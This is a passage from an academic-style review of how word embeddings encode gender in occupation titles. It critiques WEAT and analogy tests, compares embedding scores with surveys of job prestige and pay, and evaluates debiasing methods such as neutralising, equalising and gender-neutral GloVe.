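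| Source | Vectors | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan | GloVe, Common Crawl | 0.81 |
| Garg and colleagues, published | word2vec, Google News | 0.50 |
| Garg and colleagues, preprint | word2vec, Google News | 0.46 |
| Garg and colleagues, preprint | GloVe, Common Crawl | 0.13 |
| Garg and colleagues, preprint | GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 0.09 |

The results in the first and fourth rows are hard to reconcile because both use GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl. A likely reason is the choice of occupation words. Garg and colleagues' list includes *retired*, *sales*, *guard* and *mason*, which have other common uses, while most words on the 2017 list clearly name jobs. The studies also used different scores and gender words. Neither study separates these possible causes, so the correlation of 0.90 is best treated as a result for one favourable set of choices.

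The preprint also tests whether the vectors follow the actual workforce or people's beliefs about it. Garg and colleagues used crowd ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected for a smaller set of occupations. The ratings alone explained 66 percent of the variation in the embedding scores, while women's share of workers in each occupation alone explained 41 percent. In a regression with both, the ratings still predicted the scores, but women's share was no longer a statistically significant predictor.

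This suggests that a word's score reflects stereotypes more than employment. But the preprint lists ratings for only 44 occupations, and the ratings are related to employment shares, so the regression cannot cleanly separate the two. Ratings may also capture what a word like *clerk* or *dancer* brings to mind better than a census category does.

Garg and colleagues used nine sets of vectors, one per decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on American historical texts and Google Books. In every decade, occupations with more women scored as more female. The relationship was fairly loose, and one line fitted to all the decades explained 24 percent of the variation. The average score leaned male throughout but moved towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's share of these occupations rose.

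The researchers concluded that a given score meant roughly the same share of women in any decade. The preprint's estimates fit this only loosely. The slope relating scores to log odds was 47 for the 1910s and 22 for the 1990s. According to the preprint, both lines pass roughly through the origin, so a score of −0.05 would correspond to about 9 percent women in the 1910s and 25 percent in the 1990s. Both slopes have wide margins of error, so the true change may be smaller.

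The published article also reports that occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the male words in every decade. This could reflect how people wrote about work, but the constant in relative norm distance could produce the same shift.

The rankings of individual words are less reliable than the overall trend. *Nurse* ranked as the most female occupation in all nine decades, but the top ten also included *bailiff* in the 1910s and 1990s and *statistician* in the 1970s and 1980s. Garg and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from individual rankings.

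### Criticisms of the measures

All these scales depend on the gender words, or seeds, that the researcher chooses. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected seed lists from earlier studies and examined them in three collections of English text. They found little guidance on how to choose seeds, and showed that the seeds' social biases and linguistic features can affect the results. Researchers often reuse a list outside the context it was made for. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) reproduced most of the results in *Bad Seeds*.

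The list of female words printed in Garg and colleagues' preprint includes *femen*, apparently a misprint for *females*. One wrong word among twenty probably had little effect on the results, but it shows why Antoniak and Mimno want researchers to document and test their seed words.

The earlier studies took some precautions. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan took their lists from published psychological experiments, so they could not pick words to suit their results. But psychologists chose those words for people to sort, and a word that works in that task may be rare or ambiguous in a corpus. Garg and colleagues report similar results with other word lists. Changing the seed words is the most useful check for occupations, because a job title has no dependable score if it comes out female with one reasonable list and male with another.

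A second criticism, specific to WEAT, is that the test systematically overestimates bias. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved this in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. They showed that almost any word can come out as gender-biased relative to another if the lists of gender words are suitably contrived.

Part of the problem comes from the formula for the effect size, which divides the difference between the target sets' associations by the standard deviation. If each target set contains one word, the difference is always exactly twice the standard deviation, so the effect size is 2 or −2, even if the associations are 0.011 and 0.010. Larger sets reduce this problem, but dividing by the standard deviation still hides how big the difference was.

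Their alternative, the relational inner product association, is the dot product of the word's vector with a gender direction:

$$\text{RIPA}(\mathbf{w})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

Here **g** has length 1, but **w** keeps its original length. With the *she–he* direction, the original *receptionist* vector (4, 3) scores 3. Keeping the original length avoids inflating the score by dividing by a small spread, but the score then also depends on how common the word is, since that affects the vector's length.

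Using this measure, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that skip-gram does not, on average, make most words more gendered than they are in the training text, but it does exaggerate gender in words that are already gender-biased or gendered by definition. A strong score for *receptionist* could therefore overstate how gendered the word is in that text.

The proof casts more doubt on the effect sizes than on the comparison with labour statistics, which uses the single-word score. An inflated scale would not by itself make the scores of 50 occupations correlate with official figures. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) still advises taking WEAT results "with a grain of salt".

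The most famous evidence of bias, the analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper, is also the weakest. To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to …", a program usually computes *doctor* − *man* + *woman* and returns the nearest word. Standard programs exclude the three input words, so they cannot answer *doctor*. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, argue that such choices exaggerated some biases that may not exist and perhaps hid others.

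Simple geometry shows why the rule matters. Suppose *doctor* has length 1 and *woman* − *man* has length 0.6 and is at right angles to it. Their sum still has a cosine of 1/√1.36 = 0.86 with *doctor*. Few other words would be that close, so the nearest word would usually be *doctor* itself. If the program cannot return *doctor*, it must return another word, such as *nurse*, and the result looks like a stereotype. The rule does less harm in the Slovene analogies described earlier, because the expected answer was a different word, the other gender's form of the title.

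Bolukbasi and colleagues described this weakness in an appendix and used a different method for most of their analogies. They searched for pairs of words that were fairly similar and whose difference ran parallel to *she* − *he*. Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs, and for 29 pairs, at least half of the workers called the pair a stereotype. Nine of the ten called *nurse–surgeon* a stereotype. For *hairdresser–barber*, six called it an appropriate analogy and five called it a stereotype. This method still cannot return the same word twice, so it cannot show that *she* and *he* go equally well with *doctor*. This limit does not affect the occupation projections, which do not use analogies.

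*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found no correlation between WEAT scores and unfair behaviour in software. WEAT began as an indicator that vectors contain human associations, the paper notes, and researchers later used it to predict such behaviour. The finding matters a great deal to anyone auditing a recruitment system, but much less to a sociologist who wants to describe how texts present occupations.

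Counting words is a useful cross-check, although it has its own faults. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, counts how often occupations and gendered words share a sentence, and also trains word2vec vectors. It notes that "he went to the doctor" would count towards male doctors. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", so counting these phrases would make nursing look like a man's job. Counts and vectors tend to go wrong in different ways, so a result that appears in both is more convincing.

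Recent work has kept the association test but added other measures. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) calls the test arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word embeddings, and also uses pointwise mutual information, which is calculated directly from word counts. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, combine embedding similarities with the probability that a language model gives to *him* or *her*. In their new set of sentences, occupations had higher WEAT scores than objects or verbs in word2vec, GloVe and fastText. The word2vec scores were 0.155 for occupations, 0.113 for objects and 0.051 for verbs. Their printed formula does not divide by the spread, so these scores are not comparable with the 2017 effect sizes.

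### Gender directions and gender factors

A loading on a factor is also roughly a projection, which makes the two approaches easier to compare. Suppose the rows of a table *W* are the occupation vectors, scaled to length 1, so that the table of cosines is *WW*ᵀ. If **u** is one of its eigenvectors and λ the eigenvalue, the loadings are

$$\sqrt{\lambda}\,\mathbf{u}=W\mathbf{a},\qquad \mathbf{a}=\frac{W^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{u}}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

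Each title's loading is its projection onto the unit vector **a**. This is exact for principal components and approximate for the minimum-residual method that Kmetty and colleagues used. After a varimax rotation, the loadings are still projections, but onto the rotated axes.

The researcher builds the gender direction **g** from words such as *she* and *he*, whereas the gender factor's axis **a** is a weighted sum of the job titles themselves. Adding titles to the list can therefore change **a** and the loadings of the existing titles, but it doesn't change **g** or their projections onto it. A gender direction also has a male end by construction, while a gender factor may have only a female end.

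The gender direction probably accounts for little of the similarity between most titles. If two titles each have a projection of 0.08, the average in the Google News vectors, the direction contributes 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their cosine. The typical error of Kmetty and colleagues' three-factor model was about 0.06, almost ten times as large. If the projections were 0.3, the direction would add 0.09, which would matter if a whole group of titles had projections that large. Without such projections, a group of women's jobs needs something else in common to produce a factor, such as customers, children or beauty treatments.

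Bolukbasi and colleagues devised a measure that could separate these sources for any pair of words. It compares the cosine before and after removing the gender direction from both:

$$\beta(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}-\cos(\mathbf{w}_\perp,\mathbf{v}_\perp)}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}}$$

Here **w**⊥ is **w** with its gender component removed. By this measure, gender accounted for 67 percent of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*, 35 percent for *waitress* and *softball*, and −1 percent for *pitcher* and *softball*.

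These percentages depend heavily on how similar the words were before gender was removed. If two words have projections of 0.3 and a cosine of 0.5, removing gender lowers the cosine to 0.45, so β is 10 percent. If the cosine starts at 0.15 instead, β is 56 percent. *Receptionist* and *hairdresser* are presumably much more alike than *receptionist* and *softball*, so gender in this narrow sense may explain only a small part of their similarity.

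The published results of the two approaches partly agree. *Receptionist*, *hairdresser* and *nanny* were among the twelve most female occupations on the *she–he* axis, and all three appear in at least one of the lists for the fourth factor. But *librarian*, fourth on the axis, appears in none of those lists, although Kmetty and colleagues had initially selected it.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. For example, *receptionist* ranked fairly close to the middle in Charlesworth and colleagues' small collections, but it could still load highly on a gender factor because of its subject matter.

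One could test the fourth factor's label directly by projecting all 204 titles in the Common Crawl vectors onto a gender direction and comparing the projections with the titles' loadings on that factor. Women's service jobs could produce a strong overall correlation by themselves, so the correlation would also have to hold among titles outside personal service.

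## How gender and prestige are related when each is measured directly

Researchers need separate measures of gender and prestige for the same occupations to tell whether women's jobs have lower prestige than men's, because finding a separate gender factor doesn't answer that question. Surveys comparing the two measures have produced contradictory results for fifty years. A large study of American texts found a clearer pattern, in which job titles closer to words for women tend to have lower prestige.

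### Conflicting survey results

Evidence on pay is more consistent than evidence on prestige. Liepmann and Hegewisch studied American wages from 2015 to 2024 in *Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Women's Work* (2026). Among workers with similar measured characteristics, wages were about 0.2 percent lower for each additional percentage point of women in an occupation. At that rate, an occupation that is 90 percent women would pay roughly 16 percent less than one that is 10 percent women.

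One explanation is devaluation theory, which the sociologist Paula England set out in 1992. It holds that society places less value on certain work and skills, such as caring for others, because women typically provide them. If so, people should also rate women's jobs as less prestigious.

*The Cultural Devaluation of Feminized Work* (Jiang, 2025) reviews studies that disagree on whether people rate female-typed occupations as less prestigious. Bose and Rossi (1983) found lower ratings for female-typed occupations, as did Oswald (2003), who asked about 25 of them. But Treiman and Terrell (1975) found no substantial difference, and neither did England (1979) after accounting for education, on-the-job training and the complexity of the work. In an early experiment, Touhey (1974) told people to expect more women in an occupation, and they rated it as less prestigious and less desirable. Two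 later studies failed to reproduce this result.

Another study, *What is a 'Good' Job?* (Valentino, 2019), used the 2012 General Social Survey, in which 1,001 Americans each rated 90 of 860 job titles from 1 to 9. An occupation's female share had almost no correlation with its average rating (0.03) and a weak negative one with its pay (−0.13). After accounting for pay, training and industry, however, ratings followed a U-shaped curve, lowest for occupations with about 49 percent women and higher towards both extremes. Compared with an evenly mixed occupation, those with 15 percent women were rated 0.10 standard deviations higher in prestige and those with 85 percent women 0.11 higher, each about the difference associated with an extra $14,000 or $15,000 in average pay. A simple correlation can miss such a pattern because a straight line through a U-shaped curve is nearly flat.

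Valentino suggests that people rate jobs higher when the jobs fit their expectations about gender. They may admire women for doing traditionally feminine work, and a job clearly associated with one sex may give them a clearer picture of the worker. For example, she compares nurse practitioners (93 percent women, average rating 6.6) with physician assistants (67 percent women, 6.0), who have similar pay and training. The difference in ratings fits her theory, but the word *assistant* could also lower the physician assistants' rating. Respondents weren't asked why they gave their ratings, or what share of women they thought each job had.

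The direction of the curve also differs between studies. *Who Feels Prestigious?* (Krueger, 2026) cites U-shaped results from Germany and Spain, but also a Swedish study and an earlier Spanish one in which mixed occupations had the highest prestige. Because the Spanish studies disagree, differences between national cultures cannot fully explain the conflict. Krueger also asked German workers to rate the prestige of their own occupations and again found higher ratings in male- and female-dominated fields than in mixed ones.

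### Male and female titles for the same job

Pairs of job titles that describe the same work but state different genders allow a more direct comparison. In an earlier article, *How the “prestige penalty” keeps us from crossing gender lines*, Valentino compared four such pairs from the General Social Survey.

| Male title | Average rating | Female title | Average rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
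| actor | 5.740 | actress | 5.463 | 0.277 |
| automobile repairman | 4.638 | automobile repairwoman | 4.583 | 0.055 |
| waiter | 3.579 | waitress | 3.556 | 0.023 |
| masseur | 3.632 | masseuse | 3.700 | −0.068 |

The male title scored higher in three of the four pairs. Valentino interprets this as a penalty for doing work that people associate with the other sex, since most massage workers are women while most actors and car repairers are men. This explanation does not fit waiting tables, where women outnumber men by 437,680 to 243,097 but the waitress did not score higher than the waiter. Valentino suggests that people may still connect the job with a masculine restaurant culture.

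The differences within the four pairs are too small to need an explanation. Only 73 to 84 people rated each title, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Ratings of hair stylists varied the least of any occupation in the survey, with a standard deviation of 1.36. Even with that little variation, the gap between the averages of two separate groups of 80 people would typically vary by about 0.21 through chance alone, which is about ten times the gap between *waiter* and *waitress*. Valentino expected most of the differences to hold up in larger samples, which seems optimistic for every pair except perhaps *actor* and *actress*.

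In the factor analysis, the lists for the fourth factor include *waitress* but not *waiter*, although people give the two jobs almost the same prestige. Word vectors can therefore separate two job titles by gender even when the jobs differ little in prestige.

### Power and moral worth

A single prestige rating may combine judgments that have opposite relationships with gender. Psychologists often describe the feelings that a word evokes on three scales: evaluation (bad to good), potency (powerless to powerful), and activity (quiet or slow to lively or fast). MacKinnon and Langford (1994) found that these feelings help explain occupational prestige. People tend to associate power with men and moral goodness or warmth with women, so a women's job could lose prestige on potency and gain it on evaluation.

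Suppose that prestige is a weighted sum of the two:

$$\text{prestige}=a\times\text{potency}+b\times\text{evaluation}$$

Suppose prestige is a weighted sum of potency (power) and evaluation (goodness), and a given increase in femininity lowers potency by 0.3 and raises evaluation by 0.3. If both weights are 0.5, the effects cancel and prestige doesn't change. If the weights are 0.8 for potency and 0.2 for evaluation, prestige falls by 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. Survey results on gender and prestige could then differ just because the surveys' wording or respondents gave more weight to power or to goodness.

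*The Multidimensional Structure of Occupational Status*, a conference paper from August 2026, tests this idea with a survey in which people rated occupations on prestige, all three scales, and how many women they thought did the work. Female-dominated occupations scored higher on evaluation and lower on potency, as the theory predicts. Prestige correlated strongly with potency but only weakly with evaluation, so occupations with more women tended to have lower prestige.

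This supports the idea that one score can hide two opposite links. It is weaker as an explanation of why older surveys found no difference, because the links did not cancel out in the new data. For them to cancel out in the older surveys, those surveys would need to have given more weight to goodness or covered a different mix of jobs.

### A century of American text

Jiang measured gender and the different parts of prestige with word vectors, and could therefore follow the same occupations from 1900 to 2019, a period no survey covers. Jiang trained separate skip-gram vectors for each decade of two text collections, which together contained 127 billion words. Google's scans of American books supplied about 126 billion, in sequences of five words. The other billion or so came from a collection of fiction, magazines, newspapers, film and television scripts and, for recent decades, blogs and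 web pages.

Of the 255 occupations in the 1950 census, 238 had at least one title common enough for the study to use. Jiang represented occupations with longer names by averaging single words, such as *chemist* and *engineer* for chemical engineer. The study used only gender-neutral titles, so waiters and waitresses became *server*. Its results therefore cannot depend on female word forms such as *waitress*, unlike the fourth factor.

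Jiang scored each occupation on five axes, all built by averaging pairs of opposites as described earlier for gender.

| Axis | Examples of word pairs |
|---|---|
| Gender | she–he, mother–father |
| General prestige | esteemed–lowly, honorable–dishonorable |
| Potency | strong–weak, powerful–powerless |
| Evaluation, or moral standing | honest–dishonest, fair–unfair |
| Activity | fast–slow, active–inactive |

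The method for potency, evaluation and activity comes from van Loon and Freese (2023), who showed that word vectors encode these feelings and that they can be recovered using pairs of opposite words. General prestige is meant to cover any status the other three leave out, but the categories overlap somewhat. For instance, *honorable* and *dishonorable* describe both morality and status.

In vectors from the 1980s, the gender scores correlated above 0.7 with women's actual share of the work in both professional and service occupations. Jiang also compared the other four scores with survey ratings of prestige from the 1960s and around 1990. Together, the four scores explained 45 percent of the variation in the ratings when both collections and periods were pooled, and 40 to 55 percent when these were analyzed separately. That is similar to what an occupation's income alone explains (43 to 53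 percent) but well below what its education level explains (68 to 69 percent).

General prestige explained 43.5 percent of the variation by itself, and the other three scores added only 1.4 percentage points. Without general prestige, those three explained 22 percent, mostly through potency. This agrees with the 2026 survey, in which prestige was also more closely related to power than to goodness.

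### Comparing each occupation with itself

Occupations differ in so many ways that comparing engineers with cleaners says little about the effect of gender. Jiang instead asked whether an occupation's prestige changed when its own association with women changed. The model is

$$Y_{it}=\beta D_{it}+\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{W}_{it}+\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

*Y* is the prestige score of occupation *i* in decade *t*, and *D* is its gender score, with higher values meaning more female. **W** contains two other scores from the text, for education and wealth. α gives each occupation its own fixed level, which removes differences between occupations that stay the same over time. γ removes changes that affect all occupations in a decade, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient of interest, β, is the change in prestige that goes with a change in an occupation's association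 with women.

This design, a fixed-effects model, avoids one problem with the factor analysis, in which doctors and dentists scored lower than their status would suggest, perhaps because their titles appear near words for illness. Comparing doctors in one decade with doctors in another removes an error of that kind if it stays constant over time.

In the varied collection, an increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's female association went with a fall of about 0.28 standard deviations in potency. Jiang reports the same fall for general prestige, but the article's figures (a fall of 0.007, against a standard deviation of 0.037) give about 0.19 standard deviations. Both effects were smaller in the book collection, though still statistically significant.

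Moral standing did not change noticeably in either collection. Activity showed no effect in the main model and a small negative one in some checks.

The results held when Jiang compared only decades that were close together. This matters because the model assumes that the prestige of different occupations would have moved in parallel if their gender associations had not changed. This is hard to believe for cooks and mechanical engineers over a century, but more plausible over ten years. When Jiang used only ten-year changes in the varied collection, the fall in potency was again 0.28 standard deviations.

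These findings support only half of the proposed resolution, because occupations lose power in the language as they become more female but do not gain moral standing. When occupations were compared within a single decade, strongly female and strongly male ones both scored higher on moral standing than neutral ones in some decades, which resembles the curve Valentino found for prestige. This pattern in moral standing disappeared when Jiang followed occupations over time, so it may come from lasting differences between the jobs rather than their gender associations.

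### When women enter an occupation but its image stays male

The share of women in an occupation and the occupation's association with women can change at different speeds. Women made up 9.5 percent of American architects in 1980 and 28.2 percent in 2010, one of the largest increases of any occupation. Yet in the varied collection, the gender score for architects moved slightly in the male direction, from −0.09 in the 1990s to −0.12 in the 2010s.

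Jiang found that this was typical of well-paid occupations. In low- and middle-wage occupations, the image usually became more female as the share of women rose, as it did for bank tellers, cashiers and bookkeepers in the first half of the century. In the highest-paid fifth of occupations, a rising share of women had almost no effect on the image, even up to thirty years later.

One likely reason is that men still hold most of these jobs. Another is that women have mostly entered the lower ranks of the professions, while the people writers mention by name tend to be at the top. Jiang points out, for example, that women remain underrepresented among law firm partners.

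This could help explain why studies of pay disagree about professions that women have entered in large numbers. If a profession's image has not become more female, devaluation theory gives no reason to expect its prestige to fall. Using female share to interpret word vectors also has a weakness, because a profession's female share and the gender associations of its word vector can diverge for decades.

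### Which change comes first

Falling prestige could also cause feminisation. Men may leave an occupation as it loses standing, and women may then take the vacant jobs. Sociologists call this queuing, and it would produce the same association between gender and prestige as devaluation does.

Jiang tested for effects in both directions, using models that included each occupation's earlier scores. The effect of female association on potency and general prestige remained in both collections. The reverse effect was smaller and was statistically significant only in the varied collection. This favours devaluation as the main process, but the test depends on how long each change takes to have an effect, which nobody knows. When Jiang allowed for a delay in queuing, some estimates implied that rising prestige makes an occupation more female, which no theory predicts. The two processes could also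 reinforce each other.

Changes in the work itself are another possible cause, since an occupation that comes to require less skill might both lose prestige and attract different workers. Controlling for wages, education and detailed skill requirements left most estimates similar. For general prestige in the book collection, β shrank from −0.091 to −0.075 and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), partly because the skill data cover only four decades.

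A harder problem is that the gender and prestige scores come from the same vectors. Jiang acknowledges that word embeddings link such dimensions by construction, and a little geometry shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an occupation's vector moves a small distance *m* along the gender axis **g** and in no other direction. Its score on the prestige axis **p** then changes by

$$m\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{p})$$

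Making a title more female doesn't change its prestige score if the gender and prestige axes are at right angles, but automatically lowers it if the angle between them is wider. In the varied collection, β for general prestige is about −0.007/0.04 = −0.175. In this simplified case, a cosine of −0.175 between the axes, or an angle of about 100 degrees, would be enough to produce the whole effect.

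This is only a rough guide, because real vectors move in many directions at once and the model also holds education and wealth constant. Still, the axes do lean in opposite directions in these texts. That overlap reflects how people write about women and men in general, so it is evidence about the culture but not about occupations. Removing the gender component from the prestige and potency axes before scoring the occupation titles would be a useful check. Any remaining effect would be much stronger evidence that the occupations themselves had lost standing.

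### From prestige to pay

Jiang also estimated how much of the link between gender and wages passes through prestige from 1960 to 1999, combining the four prestige scores into one and adjusting for skills. Occupations with a stronger female association paid less per hour, and lower prestige accounted for 22.4 to 25.9 percent of that difference, depending on how many years the model allowed for wages to respond.

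So about three quarters of the link between female association and pay comes from something other than prestige. One possible reason is that women more often choose, or have to accept, lower pay in exchange for shorter or more flexible hours. The estimate that prestige explains the other quarter is uncertain, because it assumes that no omitted feature of a job affects both its prestige and its wages. Unionisation or working conditions could plausibly affect both.

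Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, although they measure suggested pay instead of prestige. In *Occupational gender composition is related to occupational wages*, Taylor, Salim and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample what management consultants should be paid, after randomly describing the occupation as 25, 45 or 67 percent women. People generally regard management consulting as gender-neutral. Respondents suggested nearly $1,000 a year less for the version with the most women, according to UC Santa Barbara's *In the battle of the sexes, the pay gap persists*. Men and women gave similar answers. Describing the occupation as mostly female had little effect on what respondents thought of its workers.

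That is a small difference for a consultant's salary, but it came from a single piece of information about a familiar job. *Are Occupations Associated With Women Devalued?* (Hart, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on three occupations. The job descriptions varied the share of women and the traits required, such as care for others or assertiveness, which usually go together. Changing only one of the two had a modest effect. People reliably assigned a lower monetary value to an occupation when it had both mostly female workers and stereotypically feminine requirements.

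Hart's result is relevant to the fourth factor, whose leading titles also combine gender with personal service. The factor may therefore pick out exactly the jobs that people are most inclined to undervalue, even if it is an impure measure of gender.

Both experiments compare whole occupations. *Cultural Devaluation within Occupations* studies individual jobs, using word embeddings to measure how feminine the wording of Japanese job advertisements is. This addresses a gap in Jiang's study, since women and men in the same occupation often have different employers, duties and pay.

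### Wealth, class and race

The relationship between gender and status changes again when status is measured by wealth. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) studied word vectors from a century of books and found that femininity was associated with wealth throughout the twentieth century, partly because writers often portrayed wives and daughters as displaying men's wealth. The vector for *woman* could therefore be close to those for luxury words even though women earned less than men.

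An axis that runs from *poor* to *rich* is a doubtful measure of an occupation's pay. In Jiang's varied collection for the 2010s, tailors, entertainers and auctioneers scored as relatively affluent, while nurses, pharmacists and teachers scored as relatively poor. Tailors presumably score as affluent because of expensive clothes and the people who buy them, and pharmacists perhaps score as poor because of sick customers. Talk about money in the texts is often about someone other than the worker, which may also partly explain why Kmetty and colleagues found no pay factor.

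Texts also describe rich and poor women, or Black and White women, quite differently. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (2024), Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues placed 143 occupation titles on axes for gender, race and class in GloVe vectors from 840 billion words of web text. They combined the axes in pairs to sort titles into groups such as White men or poor women. White men accounted for 59 percent of the titles in the text and 48 percent of the occupations in American labour statistics, by the researchers' definitions. For Black women, the figures were 9 and 5 percent.

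The method was less reliable for individual titles. It put 57 percent of them in the correct group for gender and race, 51 percent for race and class, and 47 percent for gender and class. Charlesworth and colleagues report that none of these rates was significantly better than chance, but their test statistics appear to be based on a chance rate of 50 percent, which should be too high when there are four groups to choose from. Based on the published shares, the chance rate for gender and race is at most about 44 percent, so the vectors probably did contain some information about the individual titles.

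Many of the errors involved occupations near the dividing lines. *Judge*, *accountant* and *bartender* were classified as White men's jobs, although women held 55 to 59 percent of these jobs. Accuracy rose to about 70 percent for occupations with a clear majority on each dimension, which for gender meant less than 30 or more than 70 percent women.

The same study sorted adjectives for personality traits and found that 59 percent were closest to white men and 5 percent to Black women. Groups that included *rich* had more traits suggesting warmth, competence and dominance. A single gender axis averages over these differences, so a link between femininity and low prestige may be much stronger for some women's jobs than for others. Jiang's gender axis used general words such as *she* and *mother*, so it could not show whether a title had moved closer to rich women or to poor ones.

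## Removing gender from occupation vectors and what remains

One way to find out why women's jobs group together would be to remove gender from the vectors and repeat the factor analysis. Computer scientists have been removing gender, which they call debiasing, since 2016, mostly to keep software from using it. Debiasing reliably weakens the link between job titles and words such as *she* and *he*, but most methods do far less to separate women's jobs from one another.

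### Neutralise and equalise

Bolukbasi and colleagues start from a gender direction **g** of length 1, built from pairs such as *she* and *he*. Their first step, neutralising, takes away a word's component along that direction and stretches the rest back to length 1:

$$\mathbf{w}\leftarrow\frac{\mathbf{w}-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{g}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{g}\rVert}$$

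*Receptionist* then scores exactly zero on the gender direction.

The method leaves gender in words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother* and *waitress*, because they would lose part of their meaning without it. The researchers found 218 of these words by searching dictionary definitions for terms such as *woman* and *husband* and checking the results by hand. They then trained a classifier to find similar words among the 3 million entries in the Google News vectors, bringing the total to 6,449. In tests the classifier scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, so the method probably keeps or removes gender wrongly for some words.

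The second step, equalising, gives the two words of a pair such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* the same vector apart from gender. Let **ν** be the average of the two vectors without its gender component. The new vectors are

$$\boldsymbol{\nu}\pm\sqrt{1-\lVert\boldsymbol{\nu}\rVert^2}\;\mathbf{g}$$

with the plus sign for the female word. For an invented example, let the three entries of a vector stand for gender, restaurant work and everything else. *Waitress* is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *waiter* is (0, 0.8, 0.6). Their average without gender is (0, 0.8, 0.3), so equalising moves them to (0.52, 0.8, 0.3) and (−0.52, 0.8, 0.3).

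After equalising, any neutralised word has the same cosine with *waitress* as with *waiter*. But *waiter*, which had no gender component before, has become strongly male, which is a mistake if writers also use it for women. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention a similar problem with *grandfather*, which is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. Equalising it with *grandmother*, which lacks this use, weakens the distinction between the two words.

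After both steps, crowd workers judged 6 percent of the top 150 *she–he* analogies to be stereotypes, down from 19 percent. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to …" changed from *nurse* to *physician*. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. The researchers also tried a softer version, which leaves some gender in the vectors to better preserve other similarities, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

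The effect on similarities between neutral words was harder to measure, because nobody knows how close *receptionist* and *softball* ought to be. Before the correction, the five occupations furthest towards *softball* on an axis from *football* to *softball* were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards they were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator. This looks like an improvement, but it is a single example, and the correction had also removed the gender component from the axis itself.

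### Confining gender to one entry

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, trained new GloVe vectors instead of editing finished ones. They reserved the last entry of each vector for gender, so that a user who doesn't want gender can drop it. Training minimises the sum

$$J=J_G+0.8\,J_D+0.8\,J_E$$

*J*<sub>G</sub> is the ordinary GloVe error. *J*<sub>D</sub> falls as words that are female by definition and words that are male by definition move apart in the last entry. *J*<sub>E</sub> penalises any gender left in the other entries of neutral words:

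$$J_E=\sum_{w\ \text{neutral}}\left(\mathbf{v}_g\cdot\mathbf{w}^{(a)}\right)^2$$

Here **w**⁽ᵃ⁾ is the vector without its last entry, and **v**<sub>g</sub> is the average difference between paired male and female words in those same entries.

*Waiter* and *waitress* have very different values in the last entry of their vectors, as intended. *Housekeeper* and *doctor* also have values on opposite sides, so the entry captures gender stereotypes as well as gender that is part of a word's definition.

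The average gender component of occupation words was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe and 0.052 in the new vectors, which is 35 percent lower. Neutralising and equalising ordinary GloVe vectors reduced it to 0.019. Even the smaller reduction, to 0.052, may leave little more than the chance level of about 0.046 mentioned earlier.

Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to testing whether vectors distinguish definitions from stereotypes. They wrote 440 questions, each with four word pairs to compare with *he–she*. One pair differs in gender by definition (*waiter–waitress*), one is a stereotype (*doctor–nurse*), and the other two are unrelated to gender (such as *cup–lid*). The definitional pair was the closest match in 97.7 percent of questions with the new vectors, 80.2 percent with ordinary GloVe, and 84.1 percent with the neutralised version. However, most of the definitional pairs had also been used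 in training. On 40 questions built from two unused pairs, the figures were 75 percent for the new vectors, 57.5 percent for ordinary GloVe, and 25 percent for the neutralised version. The new vectors' lead over ordinary GloVe is encouraging, but two pairs provide little evidence for comparing methods.

### Gonen and Goldberg's tests

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that both methods mostly hide gender bias. Both define bias as a word's component along the gender direction, and both succeed by that definition. But even when *nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, it can still be close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

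They compared each corrected set of vectors with an uncorrected set from the same corpus. In all but one of the tests, they left out words that state gender. They labeled each word female or male by its score on the *he–she* axis in the uncorrected vectors, then checked whether these labels could be recovered from the corrected vectors.

- For the clustering test, a program sorted the 500 most female and 500 most male words into two clusters without seeing the labels.
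- For the classifier test, a program learned the labels of 1,000 strongly gendered words and predicted those of 4,000 others.
- For the neighbour test, Gonen and Goldberg calculated what percentage of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, then correlated this with the word's own original score.

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, corrected | GloVe, original | GloVe, gender-neutral |
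|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match labels (%) | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classifier predicts labels (%) | 98.25 | 88.88 | 98.65 | 96.53 |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

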